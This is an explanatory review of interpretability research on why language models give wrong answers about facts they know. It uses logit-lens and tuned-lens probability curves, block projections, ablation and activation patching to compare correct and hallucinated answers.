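# Layer-by-layer probability curves and language models' hallucinations on facts they know

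## Known facts, wrong answers, and how to read a model's layers

Large language models sometimes answer a question wrongly even though they state the same fact correctly when the wording is different. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) tracked the probability of the answer across the model's layers. They found that the resulting curves differed between wrong and right answers, and a simple classifier trained on the curves distinguished the two with up to 88% accuracy.

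A language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers call a fluent but false continuation a hallucination. The model stores any information about, for example, the seventeenth-century mathematician Isaac Barrow in the same numerical parameters that produce its grammar, not in a separate list of facts.

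### Missing knowledge and failed recall

A language model can answer a factual question wrongly for two reasons. Training may not have stored the fact in the model's parameters, in which case rewording the question will not help, and the model needs an outside source or should decline to answer. Or the parameters may store the fact, but the question as worded does not elicit it. Jiang and colleagues study this second case, which they call known-fact hallucination. They define it as a wrong, evasive or irrelevant answer to a question about a fact that the same model states correctly when the question is worded differently.

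Each fact is written as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Isaac Barrow, field of work, mathematics). The model correctly completed the prompt "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of". But when the prompt was "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", the model continued "not clear from the provided biographical information", although the prompt contained no biography.

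The model in question is small, with seven billion parameters. Larger models have mostly eliminated the problem of missing knowledge, but they still give wrong answers about facts they know. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and measured storage and recall separately. To test storage, they gave each model the Wikipedia passage up to the answer and had it either continue the text or answer a question placed there. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two from subject to object and two in reverse.

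Gemini-3-Pro had stored 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. But when the models had to answer immediately, Gemini-3-Pro could not recall about 26% of all the facts despite having stored them, and GPT-5 about 34%. Letting the models produce intermediate reasoning first ("thinking") cut these shares to 11% and 12%. In the Gemma 3 family, increasing size from 1 to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts not stored from 85% to 23%, but the share stored but not recalled even with thinking rose from 13% to 32%.

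These percentages do not count known-fact hallucinations in the 2024 sense. A fact passes the recall test only if the model answers all four questions correctly, and in the larger models 40 to 50% of the failures involve reverse questions alone, whereas the 2024 prompts all run from subject to object. Calderon and colleagues also compared formal and conversational phrasings of the same questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. These tests compare overall success rates, and two phrasings can each succeed on 80% of the facts while failing on different ones, so the result is consistent with the flips that Jiang and colleagues collected by rewording prompts.

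### Reading a prediction before it is finished

Llama2-7B-chat, the model at the centre of the 2024 work, has 32 layers. At each token position it carries a vector of 4,096 numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it:

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is the vector after layer l. The term a(l) is the output of the layer's attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text. The term m(l) is the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the vector at its own position. No layer overwrites the stream, so a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

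After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (normalization) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W to get a score, called a logit, for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Since the vector has the same size at every layer, one can apply this last step early. That is the logit lens, a method from 2020:

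LogitLens(x(l)) = W · Norm(x(l))

Softmax then gives every token a probability. These probabilities are the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the lens gives the logits (0, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 0) at three successive layers. At the first of these layers, each token has probability 0.33. At the second, the first token's probability is e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. At the third, it is 148.4/152.1, or about 0.98. The sequence 0.33, 0.67, 0.98 is the first token's probability curve.

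The second token's curve in the same example runs 0.33, 0.24, 0.02. Its logit stayed at 1 between the last two layers, and its probability fell from 0.24 to 0.02 only because another token's logit rose. So a falling curve does not by itself show that any layer lowered the token's logit.

The logit lens gives sensible readings only if the middle layers represent information in roughly the same way as the last one, and often they don't. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compared the average probability that each token gets from the lens and from the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. In two other models, the lens's top token was often the input token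 at more than half of the layers.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer:

TunedLens(x(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) · x(l) + b(l))

Training chooses the matrix A(l) and the vector b(l) so that the reading at layer l comes as close as possible to the model's own final output. This rewards the correction for predicting that output, whether true or false, and not for picking up facts that the model lacks. A high tuned-lens reading at layer 5 means that the final token is already predictable from the state at that layer, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has settled on that token.

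Another reason to treat early readings with care is that the top-ranked tokens in early layers are mostly very common ones, such as determiners and prepositions. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) found this by applying the tuned lens to four models, including Llama2-7B. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first at layer 1 in more than 75% of cases, and later layers replaced about 80% of those predictions.

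The tuned lens's learned correction also does not necessarily help to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used features from each lens to predict whether Llama2-7B-chat answered trivia questions correctly. Their predictions were 77.6% accurate with logit-lens features and 77.5% accurate with tuned-lens features. The two lenses fail in different ways, which is a fair reason to use both, as Jiang and colleagues did.

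### The 2024 set-up

The experiment needed many differently worded questions about the same fact. Jiang and colleagues started from COUNTERFACT, a dataset that Kevin Meng and colleagues built for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to distinguish real changes in a model's knowledge from superficial changes in its wording. The dataset draws on Wikidata and an earlier set of paraphrased fact statements, and it has 21,919 records according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024).

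Jiang and colleagues wrote up to four wordings for each of about two dozen relations, such as birthplace, employer, capital and continent. Some wordings are unfinished statements, and others are questions followed by the opening of an answer. This gave more than 30,000 prompts, all stopping just before the object. They also removed ambiguities by hand. For example, a prompt ending in "plays as" could continue in many legitimate ways, so they changed it to "plays in the position of".

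The model answered by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable token, so each prompt has exactly one answer. An answer counted as correct if the object appeared within its first ten tokens and the answer neither contained a negation nor read like a list of options.

Everything else counted as an error, so "hallucination" is a broad term here. In a hand-sorted sample of about 200 errors, 109 named a wrong entity, 38 expressed uncertainty and 57 were irrelevant. Nearly half of the sampled errors were therefore like the answer about Barrow, which is unhelpful and odd but contains no false claim about his field.

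For each fact, the researchers then paired a prompt that the model answers correctly with one it answers wrongly, and tracked individual tokens through the layers.

| Curve | Prompt | Token followed | In the Barrow example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success curve | the one with the correct answer | first token of the correct answer | start of "mathematics" |
| Failed-recall curve | the one with the wrong answer | first token of the correct answer | start of "mathematics" |
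| Hallucination curve | the one with the wrong answer | first token of the wrong answer | "not" |

All three curves come from the last token of the prompt, because the final vector at that position determines the next token. The success and failed-recall curves both track the correct answer, but on different prompts, so comparing them bears on whether the fact surfaced at all. Comparing the failed-recall and hallucination curves shows the correct answer and the wrong one competing on the same prompt. A detector can't make either comparison, since both require knowing the correct answer in advance. It has only the curve of the token the model output, which is either a success curve or a hallucination curve. These two differ in when and how steeply they rise, which is useful for detection.

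A curve that follows only the first token can show a high probability for the correct start even when the model goes on to name the wrong city, since "New York" and "New Delhi" both begin with "New".

### Does one right answer show knowledge?

Under the 2024 definition, a fact is known if the model gets it right in at least one wording. When there are few possible answers, a model can often meet this definition by guessing. The continent relation, for example, has four wordings. A model that chose at random among seven continents each time would be right at least once with probability 1 − (6/7)⁴, or about 0.46. Nearly half of the facts it guessed at would be counted as known, and its wrong answers to other wordings of those facts would be labelled as known-fact hallucinations. Real guesses tend to repeat across similar wordings, so the true figure is probably lower, but some unknown facts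 would still be counted as known.

A model can also be right without knowing a fact by using a shortcut rather than making a lucky guess. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model placing Astrid Lindgren's birth in Sweden because her name sounds Swedish. The paper examines 1,209 COUNTERFACT items that GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, answers correctly. By its filters, 510 probably rest on such shortcuts, and 365 concern subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorized the fact. The filters show only that a shortcut was available, and Llama2-7B-chat presumably remembers more than GPT-2 XL. Still, Jiang and colleagues adapted the same dataset.

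Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, used a much stricter test of whether a model knows a fact. They gave each model three worked examples and had it answer each question six times, once greedily and five times with some randomness. They counted a fact as known only if all six answers were right and as unknown only if all six were wrong, and dropped the cases in between, about 5% of the total. They then changed the prompts for the known questions, for instance by adding an instruction to be accurate or by placing three wrong question-and-answer pairs in front. Across three models of seven to nine billion parameters, the changed prompts produced errors on 4 to 24% of the known facts. Even a prompt with only the instruction to be accurate and one worked example produced errors on 4 to 12%. Models therefore still hallucinate on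 known facts under a strict test of knowledge, which is the main thing to check about the 2024 work.

The distinction also matters in practice. Adding a request for factual answers "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, depending on model and setting, but at most about 3% of the errors on unknown facts.

Six right answers out of six almost rule out luck, but not the Swedish-name shortcut, which would work every time because the wording is the same. The labels also depend somewhat on the format. When Simhi and colleagues varied the settings, classifications agreed in 92 to 94% of cases on average, but agreement fell to about 80% without the worked examples. The 2024 prompts had no worked examples.

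Calderon and colleagues attack guessing at the source, by leaving out facts that a reader could guess from the context. For each remaining question q they take eight answers and compute g(q), the share of gradable answers that are correct. The two definitions are then:

- The model has encoded (stored) a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two storage tasks.
- The model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for every one of the four bare questions.

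A known-fact hallucination is nearly a contradiction under the second definition, since a model that reliably fails under one wording does not know the fact. The 2024 criterion requires only one success, so it is closer to the first definition. The disagreement is partly about terms. Calderon and colleagues would call Jiang and colleagues' known facts "encoded" and treat the errors as failures to recall them. The evidence also differs, because one correct greedy answer to a short prompt is a weaker sign that the model has stored a fact than getting most of eight answers right on a fact chosen to be hard to guess.

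How much this matters depends on the relation. A single correct answer is good evidence that the model has stored the fact when there are thousands of possible answers, as with an employer or a record label, but poor evidence for a continent or for a native language that can be guessed from the person's name. Because each relation has several wordings, the same data could be filtered more strictly, for example by keeping only the facts that the model states correctly in three wordings and misses in the fourth.

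## How the curves differ between correct and hallucinated answers

### The Barrow example, layer by layer

The model completes the Barrow prompt ending "in the field of" with "mathematics", and the one ending "It is" with a reply that begins with "not". Jiang and colleagues plot all three curves for this pair under both lenses.

The success curve, which tracks "mathematics" after the first prompt, rises well before the end of the network, at about the same depth under both lenses. The failed-recall curve, which tracks the same token after the second prompt, stays low at every layer, so neither lens shows evidence that the model retrieved the answer.

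The hallucination curve for "not" depends on the lens. With the logit lens, "not" becomes readable only near the final layer, while with the tuned lens it has some probability from the first layer to the last. These results are compatible. The tuned lens can detect "not" as long as it is predictable, which it was from the start. The logit lens can read it only once the model has put it into the form its output step uses, which happened at the end.

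### Averages over relations

The averages for each relation follow the same pattern:

| Curve | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Success (correct token, output by the model) | near zero in early layers, then a steep rise around layer 20 | readable from about the point where the answer emerges, and stays so |
| Failed recall (correct token, not output) | mostly low throughout | mostly low throughout |
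| Hallucination (wrong token, output by the model) | some probability well before layer 20, no comparable jump | readable only in about the last two layers |

The main contrast is between the first and last rows, which both cover tokens that the model outputs. When the model recalls a fact correctly, the token's probability rises abruptly. Jiang and colleagues think the model extracts the fact around layer 20, and they suggest that it skips this step for hallucinated tokens, guessing early and keeping the guess through the final layer.

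The hallucinated token also tends to have a lower probability at the last layer than a correct token does. The lens reading at that layer is the model's own output probability, so this part of the difference is ordinary low confidence, which can be measured without a lens.

Averaging can also hide jumps. Suppose ten curves jump from 0 to 0.8, one at each of ten successive layers. Their average climbs steadily by 0.08 per layer. A smooth average for hallucinated tokens could therefore mean that they rise gradually, or that they jump at scattered depths. For the relation between countries and capitals, Jiang and colleagues also mixed right and wrong answers in various proportions and plotted the average for each mixture. These plots can't distinguish the two possibilities, because each is a weighted average of the average curves for right and wrong answers.

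### How often the correct token comes close

A token with a low probability can still rank above all the others, so Jiang and colleagues also counted ranks under the logit lens.

| | Success | Failed recall | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ranks first | 77.57% | 31.28% | 68.04% |
| Token ranks in the top five | 93.21% | 56.71% | 92.70% |

For each relation, they calculated how often the token reached the given rank at each layer before the output, and took the highest of these shares. They then averaged these peaks over all relations, giving small relations as much weight as large ones. Because the resulting 31.28% counts only the best layer for each relation, the share of failures in which the correct token ranks first at any layer before the output is at least as high.

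Correct and hallucinated output tokens rank similarly. The shares that reach first place differ by less than ten percentage points, and the shares that reach the top five differ by half a point. The shares in the failed-recall column, which covers the correct token when the model hallucinates, are far lower. Jiang and colleagues conclude that in most of these cases the model did not extract the fact in the middle layers. But the correct token still ranks in the top five of 32,000 in more than half of the failures, which suggests the fact was often partly available.

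The correct token can reach some of those places without the model remembering the fact. If a prompt about a continent brings five of the seven continents to the top, the right one will be among them 71% of the time by chance. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) controls for this by comparing the correct token with up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. It counts the correct token as readable only if its best reading in the middle and later layers beats the best reading of every rival. Across eight models of one to eight billion parameters, 23 to 42% of failures passed this test under the logit lens. With a trained probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, 27 to 31% passed, compared with 10 to 15% when the same probe was trained on random labels. The test therefore finds a trace of the specific answer in a minority of failures, though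 the share could be higher for known facts because these failures include facts that the models may never have learned.

In a second example from Jiang and colleagues, the correct token reaches about the same probability under the failing prompt as under the successful one at the layers where recall takes place. Its probability then falls, mainly, they argue, because of late MLP blocks. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) describes the same pattern for questions on well-known subjects, such as the 1968 Nobel Prize. For obscure facts, such as the year the University of San Diego was founded, the correct token never got above rank 50 at any layer. An average curve for failed recall combines both kinds of case, and it is low mostly because of those in which the correct token never ranked high.

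### Common words as a rival explanation

"Mathematics" is a fairly rare noun, while "not" is among the most common words in English, so the two differ in more than whether they lead to a correct answer. The same imbalance affects the whole comparison, because a success curve always follows the start of the name of a city, language, sport or other object, whereas a hallucination curve follows whatever the model output. Nearly half of the hand-sorted errors were uncertain or irrelevant replies, many of which presumably begin with a common word.

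Jiang and colleagues broke that sample down by the subject's popularity, measured in Wikipedia page views over a year:

| Page views | Wrong entity | Uncertain | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 10,000 | 28 | 12 | 11 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 26 | 8 | 16 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 27 | 9 | 16 |
| over 1 million | 28 | 9 | 14 |

The mix of errors is similar in every band, with wrong entities making up 52 to 55%. Each band holds 50 to 52 errors, so the table cannot show whether obscure subjects cause more of them. The paper's main text reports a weak correlation between how obscure a subject is and how often the model errs, but its appendix reports no significant one. Jiang and colleagues infer that some process unrelated to the specific fact contributes to the errors.

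The wording of the prompt is an obvious possible explanation. After "in the field of", almost any sensible continuation is a noun, but "It is" can just as well be followed by "not", "a" or "the". Ruscio and Thompson found that without worked examples, their base models (those not yet trained to follow instructions) often began with a narrating word instead of the answer. This made measurements at the first token hard to interpret, so they put three worked examples before every question. The 2024 prompts had none, although Llama2-7B-chat is tuned for conversation and may be less likely to begin this way.

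Common words also have a typical curve. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the layer at which a model's final output token first reaches rank 1. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" reached rank 1 at about layer 5 on average, and prepositions and punctuation were also early. Nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it near layer 20. The text was 100,000 ordinary Wikipedia passages for each part of speech and was unrelated to hallucination.

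These depths closely match the 2024 curves, so the difference between the curves could come from the types of token being averaged. If every success token is a content word and nearly half of the hallucinated answers open with something like "not", the average curve for correct answers will jump near layer 20 and the average for hallucinated answers will start rising early, even if the model processes right and wrong tokens in the same way.

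Token frequency could also explain why the lenses disagree. In Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that the logit lens gives frequent tokens much less probability in early layers than the model's final output does, while the tuned lens gives them about as much as the final output. A common word will therefore tend to appear early under the tuned lens and late under the logit lens, whether or not it begins a hallucination.

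The early predictions might come from the tuned lens rather than the model. Frequent tokens contribute heavily to the lens's training loss, so the lens could have learned to favour them. Gupta and colleagues tested this by training a new lens in which "the" had a thousandth of its usual weight, and "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. They also point out that training treats all layers alike, yet frequent tokens dominate only the early ones.

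Their other check is weaker. It tests whether the tuned lens's average probabilities match those of the final output, but a lens that always returned the average output, regardless of the model's state, would also pass.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) cautions that the logit lens may miss real intermediate predictions and that the tuned lens may show ones that are not there. A tuned lens applied to the input embeddings, before the first layer, could already produce predictions that correlated above 0.90 with bigram predictions, which use only the current token to guess the next one.

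The early probability of "not" in the Barrow curve may therefore reflect little more than how often "not" follows "is". That regularity could come from the model's early layers or from the lens's correction. The difference matters for theories of how models use their depth, but much less here, because in either case the early probability has nothing to do with Barrow.

### Wrong entities on their own

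Common opening words can't easily explain the errors that name a wrong entity, which make up just over half of the sample. Gupta and colleagues examine such errors separately in an appendix. They used Gemini 2.5 to distinguish wrong facts (New York as the capital of the United States) from continuations that state no such fact (a remark that the capital is a wonderful city).

When the models were right, the first token of a multi-token answer appeared at a later layer than a single-token answer did, at about layer 25 compared with 15 in Pythia-6.9B, and 25 compared with 20 in Llama3-8B. When they recalled a wrong fact, multi-token answers did not need more layers on average than single-token ones. So some difference between correct and false recall remains after non-factual phrases are removed. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a false answer takes less computation to produce.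 But they did not match the answers for token frequency, and a wrong name may begin with a more common token than the right one.

Frequency also seems to matter among names. Ruscio and Thompson restricted their analysis to tokens containing letters or digits and calculated which tokens a model favours based on its average final state, which reflects nothing specific to the question. This baseline favoured the wrong token over the correct one in 67 to 82% of failures, and across the vocabulary it correlated with the logarithm of token frequency at about 0.5 to 0.57. Yet removing the direction associated with frequency from the final state recovered the correct token in only 2 to 5% of failures, so frequency influences the answer but usually doesn't decide it.

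Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of token type because every answer is a single letter. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens to track the probability of the chosen letter in five models on 11 datasets. On average, this probability jumped at the same layers for right and wrong choices, but it levelled off lower for the wrong ones.

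They also recorded the layer at which the model settled on its final choice for each question, so averaging could not blur this measure. Models settled on wrong choices slightly later than on correct ones in nearly every combination of model and dataset, though most of the correlations were below 0.3. This is the opposite of the early start that Jiang and colleagues report for hallucinated tokens.

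Kim and colleagues ran the closest existing test of the rival explanation, and their results favour it, but in their task the prompt lists the possible answers. Gupta and colleagues found that models already have the option letters among their top-ranked tokens by the middle layers, so the later jump is a choice among those letters, not the recall of a name. Kim and colleagues also computed probabilities among the letters alone, and the errors they studied include questions whose answers the models never knew. They call for a test on known facts.

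A few observations on free-text answers bear on the timing. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, took questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answers correctly and rephrased them until it failed. At each layer they computed

Δ(l) = log p(l)(correct token) − log p(l)(wrong token)

under both wordings, using the logit lens. A positive value means that the correct token is ahead. In one case the right answer was "Greek", and one rewording produced "English". Δ differed little between the wordings in the early and middle layers and clearly in the late ones, where the original question favoured "Greek" and the rewording "English". If an early guess had caused the error, one would expect the wordings to part sooner. The evidence is a handful of cases, however, and the logit lens reads early layers badly.

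There is also some evidence that the curves rise more steeply for true answers than for false answers of a similar kind. In *CHAIR*, Sun (2025) added up the log-probabilities of all tokens in ready-made true and false answers to questions about common misconceptions. In the clearest of three plotted questions, the totals rose by 6 to 8 per layer over the last layers for true answers and by 2 to 4 for false ones. Per token, the true answers still rose about 1.5 times as fast. But the model did not produce these answers itself, and three questions are too few to establish the size of the effect.

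Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separate wrong-entity errors that draw on a strong association with the subject from those that do not. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is an error of the first kind, because the two names often occur together. The researchers blocked attention from the subject's tokens, measured how far the model's output distribution shifted, and classed an error as associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers.

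They then disturbed the model's internal states layer by layer. Associated errors depended on the same parts of the computation as correct answers, while unassociated errors depended much less on the subject. If known-fact hallucinations behave the same way, the probability of an associated error like "Chicago" should jump much as a correct answer's does. The average curve for wrong entities would then depend on how many of them are associated errors.

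To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep only the wrong answers that are entities and compare them with correct answers of similar token frequency. The cleanest way would be to compare the curves for the same token after the same wording, such as "Paris" when it is one person's correct birthplace and when the model wrongly gives it as another's. Token frequency, word type and the end of the prompt would then be identical. Jiang and colleagues do not report such a comparison, but many of their relations have answers that recur across subjects, and their data are public.

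If "Paris" as a wrong answer still gained probability early and didn't jump near layer 20, failed recall would have its own curve shape. If the correct and wrong curves jumped together and the wrong one only ended lower, as with the multiple-choice letters, the early rise in the 2024 averages would be mostly due to common words, and the remaining difference would be lower confidence in the wrong answer.

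## Why the correct answer fails to come out

The probability curves show when a token gains or loses ground, but not which parts of the model are responsible. Jiang and colleagues therefore measured the effects of the attention and MLP blocks separately. From the results they inferred that a known-fact hallucination develops in three steps:

1. In the early layers, the model parses the question badly, and its subject in particular.
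2. Because of this, it extracts too little information about the answer in the middle layers, around layer 20.
3. In the last layers, the correct token competes with the wrong one, and the MLP blocks favour the wrong one.

In the Barrow example, the early layers would fail to gather the model's stored information about Barrow at the tokens of his name. Attention would then carry little information about mathematics to the end of the prompt, and the late MLP blocks would make "not" the most probable next token.

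### Each block's direct contribution

Because every block adds its output to the residual stream, a token's final logit is also a sum, with one term for each block:

z(t) = (1/s) · [w(t)·x(0) + Σ w(t)·a(l) + Σ w(t)·m(l)]

Here x(0) is the vector before the first layer, s is the number the final normalization divides by, and w(t) is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, including the normalization's fixed weights. The term w(t)·m(l) measures how much the MLP block in layer l directly raises or lowers the token's logit.

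Jiang and colleagues projected each block's output onto the token of interest. When the model answered correctly, attention and MLP blocks contributed about equally to the correct token, especially around layer 20. When it answered incorrectly, it still extracted some information around layer 20, but MLP blocks near the end lowered the correct token's score and contributed heavily to the wrong token's.

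A block with a negative projection onto a token lowers that token's logit, but not necessarily its probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a block that lowers every token's logit by 3 changes no probability. But the late MLP blocks lower the correct token's logit and raise the wrong token's, which makes the correct token less likely relative to the wrong one.

Part of the result was also predictable. In a hallucination, the model outputs the wrong token by definition, and that token becomes readable under the logit lens only in about the last two layers, so something in the late layers had to raise its probability. The new information from the projection is that the MLP blocks contributed more to this increase than attention did.

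The projection misses indirect effects. If an early block changes what a later block does, the effect is attributed only to the later block, so the method cannot test whether the model parsed the subject badly. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, add that such projections become less reliable the further a block is from the output. They say this is why earlier studies found components that compensate for damage only in late layers. The same bias could make late MLP blocks look more important in the 2024 results than they are.

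Late components can also push against the right answer when the model answers correctly. Ahmad and colleagues studied true-or-false judgments in four models, using only statements that the models judged correctly. One or two neurons in each model accounted for 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict, and some neurons in later layers opposed it. Some late suppression may therefore be normal. To explain hallucinations, it would have to be stronger on failing prompts than on successful ones, and Jiang and colleagues interpret their averages as showing this difference.

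### Setting blocks to zero

For their other test, Jiang and colleagues used more than 200 pairs of successful and failing prompts. They set the output of one block at one token position to zero, a procedure called ablation, and recorded how the probability of the token of interest changed. Ablation does capture indirect effects. If zeroing an early block's output at Barrow's name makes "mathematics" less likely, the answer depended on that block, directly or indirectly.

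In the first half of the model, the blocks at the subject's position mattered for successful recall but had little effect on failing prompts. In the second half, most of the processing that affected the output happened at the last token. Jiang and colleagues take the weak effect at the subject as a sign of bad parsing.

There are other possible explanations. The correct token usually already has a low probability on a failing prompt, and if that probability is 0.02, no ablation can lower it by more than 0.02. The wrong token may also never have depended on the subject. For example, the model might parse "Isaac Barrow" correctly and still continue "It is" with "not".

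Zeroing a block also doesn't remove a standard amount of information. Ahmad and colleagues place interventions on a scale where 1 leaves a component's signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it, and zeroing the component falls at a different point for each prompt. An average over 200 pairs therefore mixes interventions of different strengths. Later components also respond to the change. Of the 81 that the team tested, 52 counteracted the altered signal and 16 reinforced it. The team chose these components for their links to words for true and false, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. But a block can matter more than its ablation suggests if other components make up for the loss.

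Late suppression need not come from the MLP blocks either. For a different task, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) started from the conjecture that MLP blocks in layers 28 to 35 suppressed the incorrect answer. It then swapped the blocks' outputs between prompts and found no layer with the expected effect. The MLP blocks it had identified mainly promoted the correct answer.

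### When a readable answer loses

Such swaps are called activation patching, and what they test depends on their direction. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying a state from a failing run into a successful one tests whether the state it replaces was necessary for the right answer, while copying from a successful run into a failing one tests whether the copied state is sufficient to restore that answer. Ablation is closer to the test of necessity. The later work closest to a test of sufficiency is the revised version of *On the Tip of the Tongue*, in which Ruscio and Thompson try to repair failing runs.

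They distinguish between an answer that can be decoded from the middle and later layers and an answer that the final layer selects. Selection depends on the selection margin:

M = z(answer) − z(strongest alternative)

If the correct token has a final logit of 12 and its strongest rival has 13, the margin M is −1 and the model outputs the rival, even if the correct token was ahead at layer 20.

Ruscio and Thompson gave each of eight models 500 questions from PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure subjects. The models failed on 358 to 426 of them. In a minority of these failures, the correct token was still decodable ahead of its rivals, and the share varied with the method of reading:

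| Method of reading the layers | Failures with a decodable answer, range over models |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Tuned lens | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| Same probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.0–14.9% |
| All three readers (both lenses and the trained probe) | 9.8–16.0% |

The three readers often pick out different questions, so whether a particular failure counts as decodable depends a good deal on the method.

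To find out what would have made M positive, the researchers also measured the support for the correct token, which is how far the final state points in that token's direction, and set it to the median value from the model's successes. This made the correct first token the top prediction in 83 to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size did so in less than 1%. Setting the rival's support to its typical value in successes did so in only 3 to 8%. Most failures therefore involved unusually weak support for the right answer, not unusually strong support for the wrong one.

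This edit requires knowing the right answer, and it doesn't show why support for that answer was missing. The middle layers may have extracted too little, or later layers may have cancelled what they extracted. The share of failures it repairs also depends on the model. Among five Qwen3 models, raising the correct token's support repaired 85% of failures in the largest (14 billion parameters) but only 47% in the smallest (0.6 billion).

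When Ruscio and Thompson matched failures with similar margins, the edit repaired those with a decodable correct answer less often than those without one in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. A strong reading of the correct answer in the middle of the network is therefore a poor guide to how close the model came to giving it.

### Copying states from a successful prompt

The most direct evidence comes from questions that a model answered correctly or incorrectly depending only on the prompt's format, such as whether it used "Q:" and "A:" or "Question:" and "Answer:". Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 such pairs of correct and incorrect answers per model. The incorrect answers are known-fact hallucinations in the 2024 sense, but the failures described above are not necessarily.

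The researchers ran the failing prompt, replaced some of the states at its last token with those from the successful prompt, and let the remaining layers run. As a control, they used states from a successful prompt about a different fact. The "late" layers are the last quarter of the network.

| States copied | Correct first token, same fact | Correct first token, different fact |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the late layers | 55.6–88.9% | 0–12.0% |
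| Late MLP outputs | 50.0–90.0% | 0–9.7% |
| Late attention outputs | 24.4–64.0% | 0–35.5% |

When the late layers received the residual-stream state from the successful prompt, they usually produced the correct token, even though they could still attend to the rest of the failing prompt. So in most of these cases, something had already gone wrong in the first three quarters of the network. Copying attention and MLP outputs together also recovered 39 to 74% of the answers when done in a middle band of layers, and 21 to 45% when done in an early band.

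The late MLP outputs beat their control in all eight models and the late attention outputs in only two. Ruscio and Thompson warn against taking this as support for Jiang and colleagues' argument that the MLP blocks matter more, because a significant result for one kind of block and a non-significant result for the other do not establish a difference between them. In Qwen2.5-3B, both kinds of output recovered exactly 55.6%.

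In the attention control on Llama-3.2-3B, attention outputs from an unrelated question recovered the answer in 35.5% of cases, just as often as those from the right question. The outputs may have carried information about the format, such as that an answer should come next, rather than about the fact.

Five Qwen3 models, with 60 pairs each, gave similar results: 67 to 90% for the residual stream, 57 to 75% for late MLP outputs and 32 to 57% for late attention outputs. Again, only two models showed a significant effect of attention.

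All these figures concern the first token. When Ruscio and Thompson applied their edit of the final state during actual generation, the eight models produced the correct first token in 83 to 93% of failures but the full correct answer in only 30 to 38%. The edit changes a single step, and the model then generates the rest on its own. The curves in the 2024 work also follow only the first token, so explaining them explains at most how an answer begins.

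The numbers come from a corrected analysis. In the earlier version, Ruscio and Thompson applied the final normalization twice, because the software already returned a normalized vector for the last layer. The resulting top token matched the model's real one in only 16 to 88% of cases, depending on the model, and in 96 to 100% after the correction. They withdrew their claim that models fall into two groups, some failing because the answer is weak and others because the rival is strong. They also withdrew the claim that the effect is confined to late layers, which they had based on adding up block contributions instead of running the network with the copied states. Anyone using a lens can make the normalization mistake, and can easily catch it by comparing the last layer's reading with the model's actual output.

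### Forcing the model to accept a wrong answer

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, approached the question from the other side, by supplying the wrong answer. Each of 300 questions came with a correct and an incorrect continuation, such as "911" and "999" for the number to dial for an ambulance in the United States. Marín appended one or the other and compared the two tokens at every layer:

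κ = e^z(correct) / (e^z(correct) + e^z(wrong))

A κ of 0.5 means no preference. After the wrong answer, κ fell as low as 0.08 in LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, which makes the wrong token 11.5 times as probable as the correct one. The original version of the paper called this active suppression of the correct answer. The revised version says the model may simply be conforming to the token it was given. The logit lens often decodes a position as the token already there, so some preference for "999" at the position of "999" is unsurprising.

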